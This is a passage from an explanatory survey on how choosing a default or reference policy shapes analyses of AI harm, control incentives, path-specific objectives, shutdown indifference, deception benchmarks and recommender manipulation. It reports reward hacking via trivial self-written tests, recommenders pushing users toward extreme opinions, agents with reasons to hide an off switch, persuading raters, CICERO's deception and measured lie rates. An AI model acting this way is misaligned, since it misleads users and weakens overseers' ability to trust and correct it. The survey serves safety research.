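Neither side offers a general rule for choosing a default. Beckers and colleagues consider this a strength, since people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient by ending a painful life may be using different defaults. Richens and colleagues advise looking for the comparison that the question implies, and illustrate this with the two treatments. The table adds the size of the harm, which follows from their model given that the patient died.

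| What happened before the patient died | Implied default | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor gave treatment 1 | No treatment | 0 |
| A doctor gave nothing, though guidelines required treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | 0.6 |
| A passer-by with no duty of care gave nothing | No treatment | 0 |
| A doctor followed guidelines and gave treatment 2 | No treatment | 0.5 |

The negligent doctor and the passer-by did the same thing, with the same result for the patient. Only the doctor had a duty to act, so only the doctor did harm. The guidelines set the default for the negligent doctor but not for the doctor who gave treatment 2, because the question there is about the drug, not the doctor's conduct.

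This advice works well for someone who is looking back at a particular case and knows what they want to find out. But it can be circular, because the intuition that a person was harmed may guide the choice of the default used to judge harm. An AI system with a harm penalty needs a default before it acts, when nobody has yet asked a question that could imply one. In the medical case, its designers could take the default from standard treatment rules. If those rules prescribed treatment 2, the penalty would steer the system away from treatment 1, even though treatment 1 never kills a patient who would have recovered untreated.

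## Incentives to control a variable, and the default action that removes them

A harm penalty requires a utility function for the person affected. Designers may be unable to write one for some things, such as a user's political opinions, or may think it wrong to reward a machine for producing any particular opinion. They can instead leave the opinion unscored and try to remove the agent's reason for influencing it. Researchers draw causal diagrams to find such reasons.

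### Finding the incentive in a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. Each node is a decision, a utility or a variable that describes the environment. The agent maximises the total of the utilities. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent observes the variable before choosing.

Suppose a recommender system chooses one post for a user with moderate opinions and receives a reward of 1 for each click. A news post leaves the user's opinions moderate, and a rant makes them extreme. The number of clicks depends on both the post and the user's resulting opinions.

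| Post | Clicks from a moderate user | Clicks from an extreme user |
|---|---|---|
| News | 5 | 2 |
| Rant | 3 | 8 |

The diagram has arrows from the post to both the opinion and the clicks, and from the opinion to the clicks. The recommender does best by showing the rant, which gets 8 clicks, compared with 5 for news.

Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive by separating an action's effect through one variable from its other effects. Let U(X_d) be the utility when the agent follows its policy but the variable X takes the value it would have had under some other decision d. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some d gives

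E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

where both averages take into account what the agent has observed. In the example, a user who read the rant but kept the opinion that news would have left would click 3 times instead of 8. The recommender therefore has a control incentive on the user's opinion.

A diagram allows a control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility. Without such a path, either the decision can't affect X or X can't affect any utility, so the two averages are equal. If there is such a path, we can choose equations that create an incentive. For example, if the agent chooses 0 or 1 and every later variable on the path copies the one before it, the best choice is 1, but setting X to the value it would have had if the agent had chosen 0 lowers the utility from 1 to 0.

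*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gave an earlier test that covered any variable an agent would benefit from setting, even one it could not influence. That test would have flagged the opinion the user held before seeing any post.

### What the test leaves out

The definition compares the optimal decision with every alternative, and a difference from any one of them is enough to establish an incentive. Nobody has to choose a baseline, but the result gives neither the strength nor the direction of the influence. Suppose the recommender could also show a conspiracy video, which gets only 1 click but would leave the user so extreme that a rant would get 10. The rant's effect on the user's opinion gains 5 clicks compared with news but loses 2 compared with the video.

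An incentive to control a variable can also be an incentive to keep it as it is. If extreme users clicked on rants 4 times instead of 8, the recommender would choose news, and a user who became extreme would click 2 times instead of 5. The test would still detect an incentive to control the user's opinion, but the recommender would benefit from keeping the user moderate.

A path also shows only that an incentive is possible, so the test is most useful for ruling incentives out. Suppose news gets 5 clicks from everyone, while a rant gets 3 from a moderate user and 4 from an extreme one. The recommender chooses news and gets 5 clicks whatever the user's opinion, so it has no incentive to control that opinion, even though the diagram is the same.

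Intention is a separate question. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) ties it to the agent's reasons for choosing its policy. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, distinguishes two versions, which disagree about the recommender:

- Additive intent: the recommender intended to change the opinion if news would have done as well as the rant, had the change been guaranteed anyway. News gets only 2 clicks from an extreme user, so by this definition it did not.
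- Subtractive intent: the recommender intended the change if the rant would have done no better than news without it. The rant gets only 3 clicks from a moderate user, so by this definition it did.

Both versions have the same graphical test as the control incentive, so the diagram cannot separate them.

The result also depends on how the modeller draws the causal graph. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls the analysis descriptive because it starts from a given graph. Carey gives the example of a Q-learner, a system that estimates the total reward each action will lead to and picks the action with the highest estimate. We can model the same physical system in two ways. If we treat the whole system as an agent pursuing reward, it has a control incentive on the next state of the world. If we treat only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent, the next state is a side effect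 and the incentive disappears.

Whether there is a control incentive can also depend on whether we count several programs as one agent. Suppose one program chooses posts to maximise reading time, which does not depend on opinions, and another sells advertisements that users with extreme opinions click more often. The first program has no control incentive on opinions, but the pair would have one if we counted them as a single agent with a shared reward. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026), whether a group counts as one agent depends on whether we can view its joint actions as rational and goal-directed.

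### Scoring the agent as if it could not move the opinion

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberately influencing it. For example, there may be no acceptable way to rank political opinions, or the law may forbid rewarding an agent for moving a market price. If the delicate part is the system that computes the reward, an agent that alters it might also remove the penalty for doing so.

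A path-specific objective rewards only the effects of an action that do not pass through the delicate state. It works in four steps.

1. Choose a default action ā, and assume a policy for the agent's later actions.
2. Work out Z(ā), the value that the delicate state would have had under the default action, with the same background noise.
3. For each possible action a, compute the utility with the delicate state fixed at Z(ā) and everything else responding to a.
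4. Choose the action with the highest utility.

Written as an effect relative to the default, the score is

U(a, Z(ā)) − U(ā, Z(ā))

Richens and colleagues used the same method when they removed Alice's theft but kept Eve's behaviour fixed. The table omits the subtracted term, which is the same for every action.

| Objective | Opinion used in the score | Score for news | Score for rant | Choice |
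|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The one that the post produces | 5 | 8 | Rant |
| Path-specific, news as default | Moderate | 5 | 3 | News |
| Path-specific, rant as default | Extreme | 2 | 8 | Rant |

The diagram for the path-specific objective is the same whichever post is the default. The score uses the opinion that results from the default post, so no path runs from the recommender's choice through the opinion to its reward, and the recommender has no control incentive on the opinion. But if the rant is the default, the recommender still posts the rant and the real user becomes extreme, just as under the ordinary objective. To remove the incentive, the designer only has to fix an opinion that doesn't depend on the recommender's choice, but whether the recommender then behaves well depends on which opinion the designer fixes.

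The default can change the ranking because it sets the opinion at which the objective compares the posts. If each post and each opinion added a fixed number of clicks, changing the default would shift both posts' scores equally. Here, news gets 2 more clicks than the rant from a moderate user but 6 fewer from an extreme one, so changing the default reverses the choice.

### Where the default comes from

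Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the delicate state:

- A policy baseline simulates how it would change under a trustworthy reference policy. They consider this the most principled choice, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system.
- A state baseline uses a rule for how it tends to change by itself.
- A fixed state keeps it at its present or initial value, which works if it would have changed little anyway.

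Fixing the user's opinion at its present value and predicting it under a baseline policy can lead to different choices. Suppose the user's friends are about to make the user's opinion extreme, whatever the recommender does. With the opinion fixed at its present value, the recommender posts news and gets 2 clicks. With a baseline policy of always posting news, it predicts the extreme opinion and posts the rant. Carey proposes another default for this setting, scoring the clicks the user would give after seeing posts that change no preferences.

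Several earlier proposals are special cases. Decoupled approval, for example, gives the agent feedback on a different action from the one it took, sampled from the same policy. Farquhar and colleagues classify it as a policy baseline in which the agent's own policy supplies the default. Suppose the recommender used such a default and currently posts rants with probability p. The average score would be 5 − 3p for news and 3 + 5p for the rant, so the rant would score higher whenever p is above 1/4. A recommender that began with 30% rants would move toward posting only rants, and one that began with 20% would move toward only news. The policy as a whole affects the opinion used to score each choice, even though no single choice affects the opinion used to score it. Farquhar and colleagues advise against letting the fixed value depend on the current policy, because the usual proofs that training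 converges would no longer apply.

The first test of the method used a small world where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective, which fixes the person's position, takes the long path and earns 1. If this agent has a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes pushes the person in by accident. It then takes the short path, since the person is already in the river, and its average score is 1.43. Deducting 11 points for pushing the person would give the same behavior scores of −1 for the ordinary agent, 1 for the path-specific agent, and 0.9 for the path-specific agent that sometimes acts at random.

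Side-effect penalties would give an agent a reason to avoid knocking the person into the river by accident, whereas the path-specific objective only removes any advantage from doing so on purpose.

### The recommender experiment

The second test used a simulation built by Krueger and colleagues, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. A recommender received a reward of 1 for each click. Users who clicked became more loyal and so appeared more often, and users became more interested in the topics they saw. The recommenders were small neural networks trained for 2,000 steps. Every 10 steps, copies of the best replaced the worst.

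This selection can favour recommenders whose earlier choices made their users more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate, meaning the recommender should have no incentive to influence them, but allowed it to influence loyalty. They changed the score used for selection and tried three baselines: the users' starting preferences, the preferences that would follow from random recommendations, and a rule under which each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more popular at every step.

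Over 100 runs, all three slowed preference drift compared with ordinary training, without a meaningful loss of accuracy or an appreciable change in loyalty. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two, and none added more than 15% to the training time. A rival method, which moves recommenders between groups of users, reduced drift at first but eventually increased it, because it made the recommenders more accurate.

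Preferences drifted under every method, and even under random recommendations. The simulation makes users like whatever they see, so an accurate recommender strengthens their tastes even if it has no incentive to. The three baselines gave similar results, but the choice of default may still matter in other settings, because preferences changed slowly in this simulation and none of the baselines resembled a default of posting rants.

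### What experiments cannot reveal

To score the rant with news as the default, a designer needs to know how a user would respond to the rant while holding the opinion that news would have left. Experiments can estimate such an effect over a single time step, but generally not over several. The difficulty arises when the action affects some variable that in turn affects the outcome by two routes, one that the objective counts and one that it ignores. (Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reverse this condition when they restate the theorem, but their example fits it.)

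Loyalty can be such a variable. Suppose posts A and B each make half of all users loyal. Loyal users read more and become extreme, and the others stay moderate. A loyal user clicks 10 times if moderate and 4 times if extreme, while other users click twice whatever their opinion. Post A also gets one extra click from every user. With A as the default, A scores an average of 4 clicks per user. B's score combines each user's loyalty after B with their opinion after A, so it depends on whether the two posts make the same users loyal.

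| Users whom B makes loyal | Clicks from them | Clicks from the rest | Average for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same ones as A | 4 | 2 | 3 | A |
| The ones A does not | 10 | 2 | 6 | B |

Every experiment on posts, loyalty and opinions would give the same averages in both cases, because nobody can observe how the same user reacts to A alone and to B alone. The best choice when the default is known can therefore depend on a fact that no experiment can reveal.

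A simulator avoids the problem because it can replay the same user with the same noise. Without a simulator, designers need further assumptions. Carey cites work in which Carroll and colleagues infer users' hidden preferences from gradual changes in their behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues correctly note that even inaccurate estimates remove the control incentive, but a recommender whose estimate wrongly fixed the user's opinion at "extreme" would still post rants.

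### Influence without an incentive

Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that influence not aimed at it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure on the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because people already face influences from many directions.

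A small change to the example shows what happens without stability. If moderate users clicked on a rant 6 times instead of 3, the recommender would choose the rant over news even with news as the default. It would make the user extreme even though it gains nothing from the change in opinion. Accidents can have lasting effects too. Suppose the recommender fixes the opinion at its present value each day, and posts a rant by mistake once in 20 days on average. After the first mistake the user is extreme, so the recommender now chooses rants, by 8 clicks to 2.

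Farquhar and colleagues say that one example can prove a system unstable, but that stability seems hard to prove. Their own recommender simulation is unstable. Carey leaves open the question of when delicate variables are robust to unintentional influence.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses a broader notion of incentive that also covers such side effects. For instance, an agent rewarded only for acting unpredictably has no control incentive on anyone's preferences, but its random behaviour may still change them. For the same purpose, Carey defines an agent as having an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves that variable more than a chosen distance from where a baseline policy would have left it. Whether an agent has an impact incentive can therefore depend on the choice of baseline. The recommender with the rant as its default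 has an impact incentive on the opinion relative to a policy of posting news, but none relative to a policy of posting rants.

Designers can also penalise this distance. Suppose the user's opinion moves a distance of 1 when they become extreme, and the penalty is λ times the distance from the opinion they would have held after seeing news. The rant then scores 8 − λ, so the recommender chooses news once λ exceeds 3. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes caps on how far and how fast a system may move preferences from where a reference policy would have left them. It notes that the right baseline depends on cultural and developmental context.

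Carey points out that an impact penalty creates a control incentive because it makes a user's opinion affect the agent's score. Carey thinks this is appropriate when designers know what they want to preserve, such as when they want a recommender to counteract extremist propaganda from others. A path-specific objective suits cases where people should be free to change their minds as long as the system does not manipulate them. A penalty can also compare the overall spread of opinions under the two policies. Experiments can measure this without observing the same user under both.

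### Shutdown and approval

*Human Control* (2023) applies the idea to an instruction to shut down. Under a method called causal indifference, an agent plans for a mixture of worlds where the instruction arrives and worlds where it doesn't, and ignores its own influence on which occurs. It therefore gains nothing by hiding the off switch. The designer still has to choose the probability that the agent assigns to the instruction arriving. If preparing for shutdown lowers utility by 1 and avoids a loss of 10 when the instruction comes, the agent prepares only if that probability is above 10%.

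Other researchers have trained agents with path-specific objectives in signalling games, to discourage deception. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) removes incentives without choosing a default state. The agent maximises only its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which estimates how much the action improves future prospects. Since later rewards no longer count, the agent has no control incentive on later states.

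In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write test cases that were trivial to pass. A model trained with Farquhar and colleagues' method earned less measured reward but did better on high-quality tests kept out of training. However, the method also prevents the model from learning good long-term strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The model also still has an incentive to influence the approval it receives, for example by persuading a human rater that a bad action will turn out well.

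## Deception judged against a reference policy

An agent that persuades a rater that a bad action will turn out well has misled the rater, but philosophers usually call this deception only if the agent meant to do it. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, set out three conditions that a program can check from behaviour. A signaller S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if:

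1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. An agent intends an outcome if it would be willing to switch to a reference policy were that outcome guaranteed. Checking for intention therefore requires choosing a reference policy.

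### Where the test for intention comes from

The test builds on *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make some alternative at least as good as what the agent did. The analyst chooses which alternatives to consider.

In one example, a man can take either of two jobs or none. Both jobs pay $1,000, which is worth 5 to him, and working costs him 1. The first job would also impress his girlfriend, which is worth 3 to him, and the second would please his parents, which is worth 2. The first job is therefore worth 7, the second 6 and unemployment 0, so he takes the first.

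- If the alternative is no job, guaranteeing the money would make unemployment worth 5, and guaranteeing the girlfriend's admiration would make it worth 3. Only the two together, at 8, would make him switch, so he intended both.
- If the alternative is the second job, guaranteeing her admiration would raise it to 9, which is enough by itself. He intended only to impress her, because he would have earned the money anyway.

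Comparing an action with every alternative is still a choice of baseline. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a philanthropist who funds five schools and four clinics instead of two schools and five clinics. With all alternatives included, their test for intent implies that the philanthropist intended to support only the schools. They suggest comparing the action with the default action, and sometimes also with what society regards as the moral choice. Someone who saves one person instead of two, to avoid ruining a pair of shoes, counts as intending to spare the shoes only if saving both is among the alternatives. In a test for deception, an honest policy can serve as the moral choice.

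### The war game

In Sahbane and colleagues' first game, S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, and T sees this and then decides whether to attack. S earns 2 if T does not attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. T earns 1 for attacking a weak S or not attacking a strong one.

S does best by always defending, and T does best by attacking only when S retreats. When S is weak, T then falsely believes that S is strong, because T holds back as it would have done had it observed strength, and would have attacked had it observed weakness. S does not believe that it is strong, since it would defend whatever it observed. (By the same test, S does not believe that it is weak either, but the third condition requires only that S lack the belief it induces.)

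To check intention, suppose that T will hold back whatever S does.

| S's policy | Average when T responds | Average if T never attacks | Payoff when weak, if T never attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2 |
| Honest: defend if strong, retreat if weak | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Always retreat | 0.1 | 2.1 | 3 |

If there were no threat of attack, the honest policy would yield 3.0 and always defending would yield only 2.9. S would then be willing to switch to the honest policy, so it intended to prevent the attack. From this, Sahbane and colleagues conclude that S deceives T.

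The paper does not try "always retreat" as the reference policy, but the result can be calculated from its payoffs. Always retreating is worth only 2.1 to S even with no attack, so S would rather keep defending. The test therefore finds no intention, and the same conduct no longer counts as deceptive. S prefers to defend because retreating lowers its payoff by 1 whenever it is strong, which has nothing to do with misleading anyone.

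If we judge only the case where S is weak, retreating safely has a payoff of 3 and defending has a payoff of 2, so we again find the intention under either reference policy. This is the better comparison, because T has a false belief only when S is weak.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* defines intention in a way that can guarantee an outcome in some cases and not others, but still averages the payoff over all cases. With the honest policy as the reference, S intends to prevent an attack only when weak, since a strong S would defend anyway. With "always retreat" as the reference, there is still no intention under this definition. Sahbane and colleagues explain their example by comparing whole policies, though their algorithm checks the cases one at a time.

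### Two ways to prevent it

Sahbane and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, a path-specific objective, trains S as though its signal could not affect T's decision. The second, shielding, starts from a reference policy known to be safe. When training finds a better policy, the shield checks whether it is deceptive relative to the current reference. If it isn't, the agent adopts it, and it becomes the new reference.

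Both remedies produced the honest policy in the war game. In the second game, T guesses which of three numbers S has seen. S usually gains when T guesses correctly, but one time in ten it would gain more from a particular wrong guess. An unrestricted S then reports the wrong number. T still does best to trust the report, which is right 90% of the time.

Shielding again produced the best honest policy. The path-specific objective removes all influence on T, including honest influence. Influencing T was the agent's only way to earn reward, so the agent trained on this objective learned nothing. Left with no information, T guessed correctly a third of the time, which is worse than it would do with a signaller that sometimes lies.

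Shielding avoids this but depends on the reference policy it starts with. If the shield started with "always retreat" in the war game and compared average payoffs, it would accept the deceptive policy. Sahbane and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their games last one step, T's policy is fixed, and the shield checks every possible case, which may be impractical in larger settings.

### Contradicting a neutral answer

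Nobody knows a language model's payoffs, so *The Reasons that Agents Act* also gives a version of the test that relies only on behaviour. An agent intends an outcome if it acts differently when that outcome is guaranteed. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended a dose. By this test, GPT-4 intended to get the user an ambulance when it gave the first answer.

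The test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make it. More likely, GPT-4 refused because the added sentence made the request look dangerous.

Most benchmarks do not test for intention. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says under neutral prompting. They ask the model about a fact three times without pressure, and add two indirect questions if the fact has a yes-or-no answer. They then give it a reason to say something false, such as a request to write a misleading press statement. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the model has no belief to contradict and its statement does not count as a lie. Evasive answers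 don't count either. The researchers build the intent to mislead into the scenarios and do not check for it in each response.

In tests of 30 models on 1,500 examples, lie rates among the best-known models ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power gave more accurate neutral answers but tended to lie more. These rates describe models from early 2025. When *Lies We Can See* (2026) ran the public part of the benchmark on 12 models, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high on honesty.

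If the benchmark used the truth as its baseline, it would measure accuracy as well as honesty. A model that sincerely repeats a misconception would fail, and one that says something true while believing it is false would pass. *Did you lie?* (2026) tells its judge that a true statement can be a lie.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that a prompt can change a model's beliefs, in which case the model may be honest when it contradicts its earlier neutral answer. For this reason, Ren and colleagues avoid prompts that claim new evidence. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, in a way meant to remove the pressure, and its replies matched their labels in 83.6% of cases. But if pressure had changed the model's beliefs, removing it might change them back, and the model might then say it had lied when it had been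 sincere.

Judging deception against a model's answer without context can mistake a reasonable change of mind for a lie, most clearly when the context includes an expert's opinion. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) asks a model science and mathematics questions without context, then asks again after a user claims expertise and prefers another answer. If the model switches to the user's answer, the paper calls this sycophantic lying. Suppose the model gives answer B a probability of 60%, answer A 30%, and the other two options 10% in total. An expert who is right 90% of the time, and otherwise equally likely to pick any wrong option, says A. By Bayes' rule, A now has a probability of about 92%, so an honest model should switch. If the baseline were what the model would conclude from all the evidence, this switch would not count as a lie. Switching would still be a lie in other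 cases, such as when the model has good reason to be certain of B.

*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) avoids comparing contexts by asking the model, in a single prompt, to give a deliberately wrong answer and to state how confident it is that the answer is true. The method works only if the model reports its confidence honestly while following an instruction to answer falsely.

Some tests have no neutral answer to use as the baseline. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that in one of MASK's six categories, the prompt privately gives the model the facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. The baseline in this category is the facts in the prompt. Smith and colleagues use an example from it to ask whether such a model is trying to deceive anyone or only playing a role.

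### Whose belief counts in role-play

Role-play can change whether a statement is labeled a lie. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They call a statement a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says. They chose this baseline for safety, because a user sees the same falsehood whether or not the model is playing a character.

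They used the resulting 8,916 responses to test eight probes, simple classifiers meant to detect lies from a model's internal activity. Many failed, especially when the true and false answers both followed the character's prompt. If the character's beliefs were the baseline, every label in that test would flip. The flat-earther would be honest when saying the Earth is flat and lying when saying it is round. A probe that tracked the character's beliefs would then succeed instead of failing.

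This doesn't account for all the failures. Another test uses a prompt requesting 7 + 6 in square brackets and compares a correct answer in the wrong brackets with a wrong answer in the right ones. The test involves no character, so changing whose beliefs count makes no difference. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of three such tests for misleading cues, and von Klinski and colleagues found that many tracked whether a response followed instructions, or how likely it was, rather than whether it was true.

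*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains probes on one kind of lie and tests them on others. In training, a lie is a wrong answer to a statement that the model judges correctly when it isn't told to deceive. In one of the tests, a lie is a choice that differs from the one the model makes under neutral conditions. The neutral baseline therefore determines both what the probes learn and how they are scored.

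### What the listener believed before

Other measures look at the listener. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, propose "belief misalignment", which compares the listener's errors before and after a conversation:

(errors after − errors before) / number of messages from the speaker

In one example, a buyer wrongly believes that a house has a garage and a basement. An honest seller corrects both errors in three messages and scores −2/3 on belief misalignment. An older measure, deceptive regret, counts every change in the buyer's beliefs, whether toward the truth or away from it. The same seller scores 2 on this measure, which usually runs from 0 to 2.5, and so appears deceptive. Across 60 conversations that people rated, belief misalignment correlated with their judgements at 0.788 and deceptive regret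 at 0.738.

Abdulhai and colleagues rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1, which hides the baseline. They say that raw scores for the house task generally run from −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling is linear between those limits, a conversation that leaves the number of errors unchanged scores 0.67. Without instructions to deceive, the eight models' average scores on this task ranged from 0.20 to 0.67, so none would have left buyers with more errors on average than they started with.

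The same applies to the paper's main result on training, a 77.6% reduction in deception from reinforcement learning. This percentage comes from comparing an ordinary model's score of 0.49 with the trained model's 0.11. On the raw scale these scores would be about −0.27 and −0.84, so both models reduce the buyer's errors and the trained one reduces them more. The trained model still ranks as less deceptive, but the percentage depends on the scale's zero point.

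Suppose a seller corrects both of a buyer's errors but lies about the size of the house. The buyer now has one error instead of two, which counts as an improvement. An honest seller would have left none, so against that reference policy the seller has caused one error. Telling a model to be honest does not reliably provide that reference policy. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model told to be truthful scored 0.75 on this task, higher than any of the eight models scored by default.

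The war game is a clearer case. Before S acts, T thinks S is strong with probability 0.9. If S always defends, T learns nothing from seeing it defend, and the probability stays at 0.9. A measure that compares T's beliefs before and after S acts therefore finds no deception. Under the honest policy, T would have learned that S was weak, so the deceptive policy leaves T badly mistaken relative to that baseline.

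A comparison with earlier beliefs also assumes that those beliefs would otherwise have stayed the same. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) compares people's belief in a conspiracy theory before and after a model argued for or against it. The study had no group without such a conversation. The paper justifies this with earlier experiments that found almost no change among people who discussed an unrelated topic with the model. Those experiments are good evidence that beliefs would stay the same over a short conversation, but weaker evidence for months of use, when news and friends may also change people's minds.

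### Definitions without a reference policy

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein et al., 2023) calls a system deceptive if it regularly creates false beliefs in others "in the pursuit of some outcome other than the truth". This definition does not require the system to have beliefs or goals, and it includes no reference policy. *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (Chen, Fang et al., 2025) also leaves out intention. It defines a signal as deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that conflicts with the signaller's and acts rationally on it, and the signaller actually or potentially benefits as a result.

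These definitions suit cases where every reasonable baseline gives the same answer. Park and colleagues describe how CICERO, Meta's system for the board game Diplomacy, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. The promise misled England relative to both what it believed before and what an honest ally would have told it.

In other cases, whether a signal produces a gain depends on the alternative it is compared with. In the war game, a weak S that defends earns 2. If it had honestly retreated, it would have earned 1, so the signal gains it 1. But if T had been unable to see what S did, T would not have attacked, because S is probably strong. S could then have retreated safely and earned 3, so against that baseline the signal loses it 1. Counting "potential" gains makes the condition easier to meet, but still doesn't specify which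 alternative to use.

"In the pursuit of" also implies a comparison. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may want its owner to believe something false, or it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. They suggest checking whether the dog still whines when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it does, it is probably acting from habit. This test changes the listener instead of the speaker's policy, but it still involves a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Repeated observation can't replace the test, because a habit and a strategy can produce the same pattern.

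Park and colleagues' examples of deception include sycophancy, in which a chatbot agrees with whatever its user thinks. If the user already holds a false belief, agreement may leave it unchanged, so the chatbot has induced no false belief compared with the user's earlier state. It has misled the user only compared with a chatbot that would have corrected the mistake. Counting such cases as deception therefore requires an honest reference policy, which the definition doesn't mention.

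## Manipulation judged against an uninfluenced person

A chatbot that agrees with a user's mistake leaves a false belief in place, but people also object to some influence that involves no falsehood. For example, someone can deliberately keep a friend off a plane by describing recent crashes that really happened. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) gives this example and treats deception as a special case of manipulation. It describes manipulation along four dimensions: whether a system has an incentive to change people, whether it acts on that incentive systematically, whether people are unaware of the influence, and whether the influence harms them.

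Judging harm requires a baseline. The simplest is the person's initial state, but this makes every significant change suspect, even though people change without any manipulation, often for the better. A news recommender that keeps a reader informed changes the reader's beliefs every day. The alternative baseline is how the person would have changed naturally. This allows for ordinary change, but nobody can observe the same person in a world without the system.

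Some researchers avoid the problem by calling all intentional influence manipulative. Carroll and colleagues reply that a program choosing the order of a student's mathematics exercises has an incentive to change what the student believes, and would be useless without that incentive. The student can also knowingly ask for that influence.

### Estimating natural preference shifts

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate how the preferences of a recommender's users would shift naturally. Ideally, natural shifts would be those of a user who knew all the available content and had full control over how their tastes developed. No such users exist, so they substituted users who see random recommendations.

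They represent an item as a list of numbers x and a user's preferences as another list u, and the user's engagement with the item is the product x·u. The distance between the preferences that a recommender produces and the natural ones is

D = Σ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜⁿᵃᵗ]

where xₜ is the item that the user picks at step t, uₜ is the user's preferences under the recommender, and uₜⁿᵃᵗ is the user's natural preferences at that step. In the earlier example, a rant got 8 clicks from a user whom it had made extreme, and would have got 3 from the same user with moderate opinions. If the user would naturally have stayed moderate, the rant adds 5 to the distance.

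The estimate takes four steps.

1. Collect records of what past recommenders showed and what users chose.
2. Train a neural network to predict a user's next preferences from that history. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers assume a formula that links preferences to choices, and the network learns the preferences that best explain the recorded choices.
3. Let the network stand in for the user. Show it random items, sample a choice, add the choice to the history, and repeat.
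4. Do the same with the new recommender, and compare the two sets of preferences.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users who started with similar tastes. Users chose more predictably when they had certain other tastes, so a recommender could raise engagement by shifting them towards those tastes. One recommender maximised engagement at the next step only, and another used reinforcement learning to maximise it over time. Each also had a penalised version, which gave equal weight to engagement as judged by the user's current, initial and natural preferences. The table gives the total engagement with the items users picked, judged by each set of preferences.

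| Recommender | Preferences it produced | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next step, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

When each recommender is judged by the preferences it produced, the ordinary long-term recommender is the best of the four and its penalised version is the worst. Using either baseline instead reverses their positions. The two baselines rank all four recommenders in the same order, even though random recommendations moved users away from their initial tastes, in the opposite direction from the ordinary recommenders. In this simulation, having a baseline that the recommender couldn't influence mattered much more than choosing the right one.

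The distance can also be negative. For the penalised long-term recommender, the distance from initial preferences is 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93, which means users' choices suited their old tastes better than their new ones.

The learned model estimated the baselines only roughly. It put the ordinary long-term recommender's engagement under natural preferences at 2.05, when the true value was −1.09. Its totals still ranked the penalised versions above the ordinary ones. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to change users, and that real users' preferences probably change in more complicated ways. A wrong formula for how users choose would also distort the estimates. In their tests, however, a wrong formula also predicted users' choices less accurately, and a company could check those predictions against real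 data.

### What replaces the recommender

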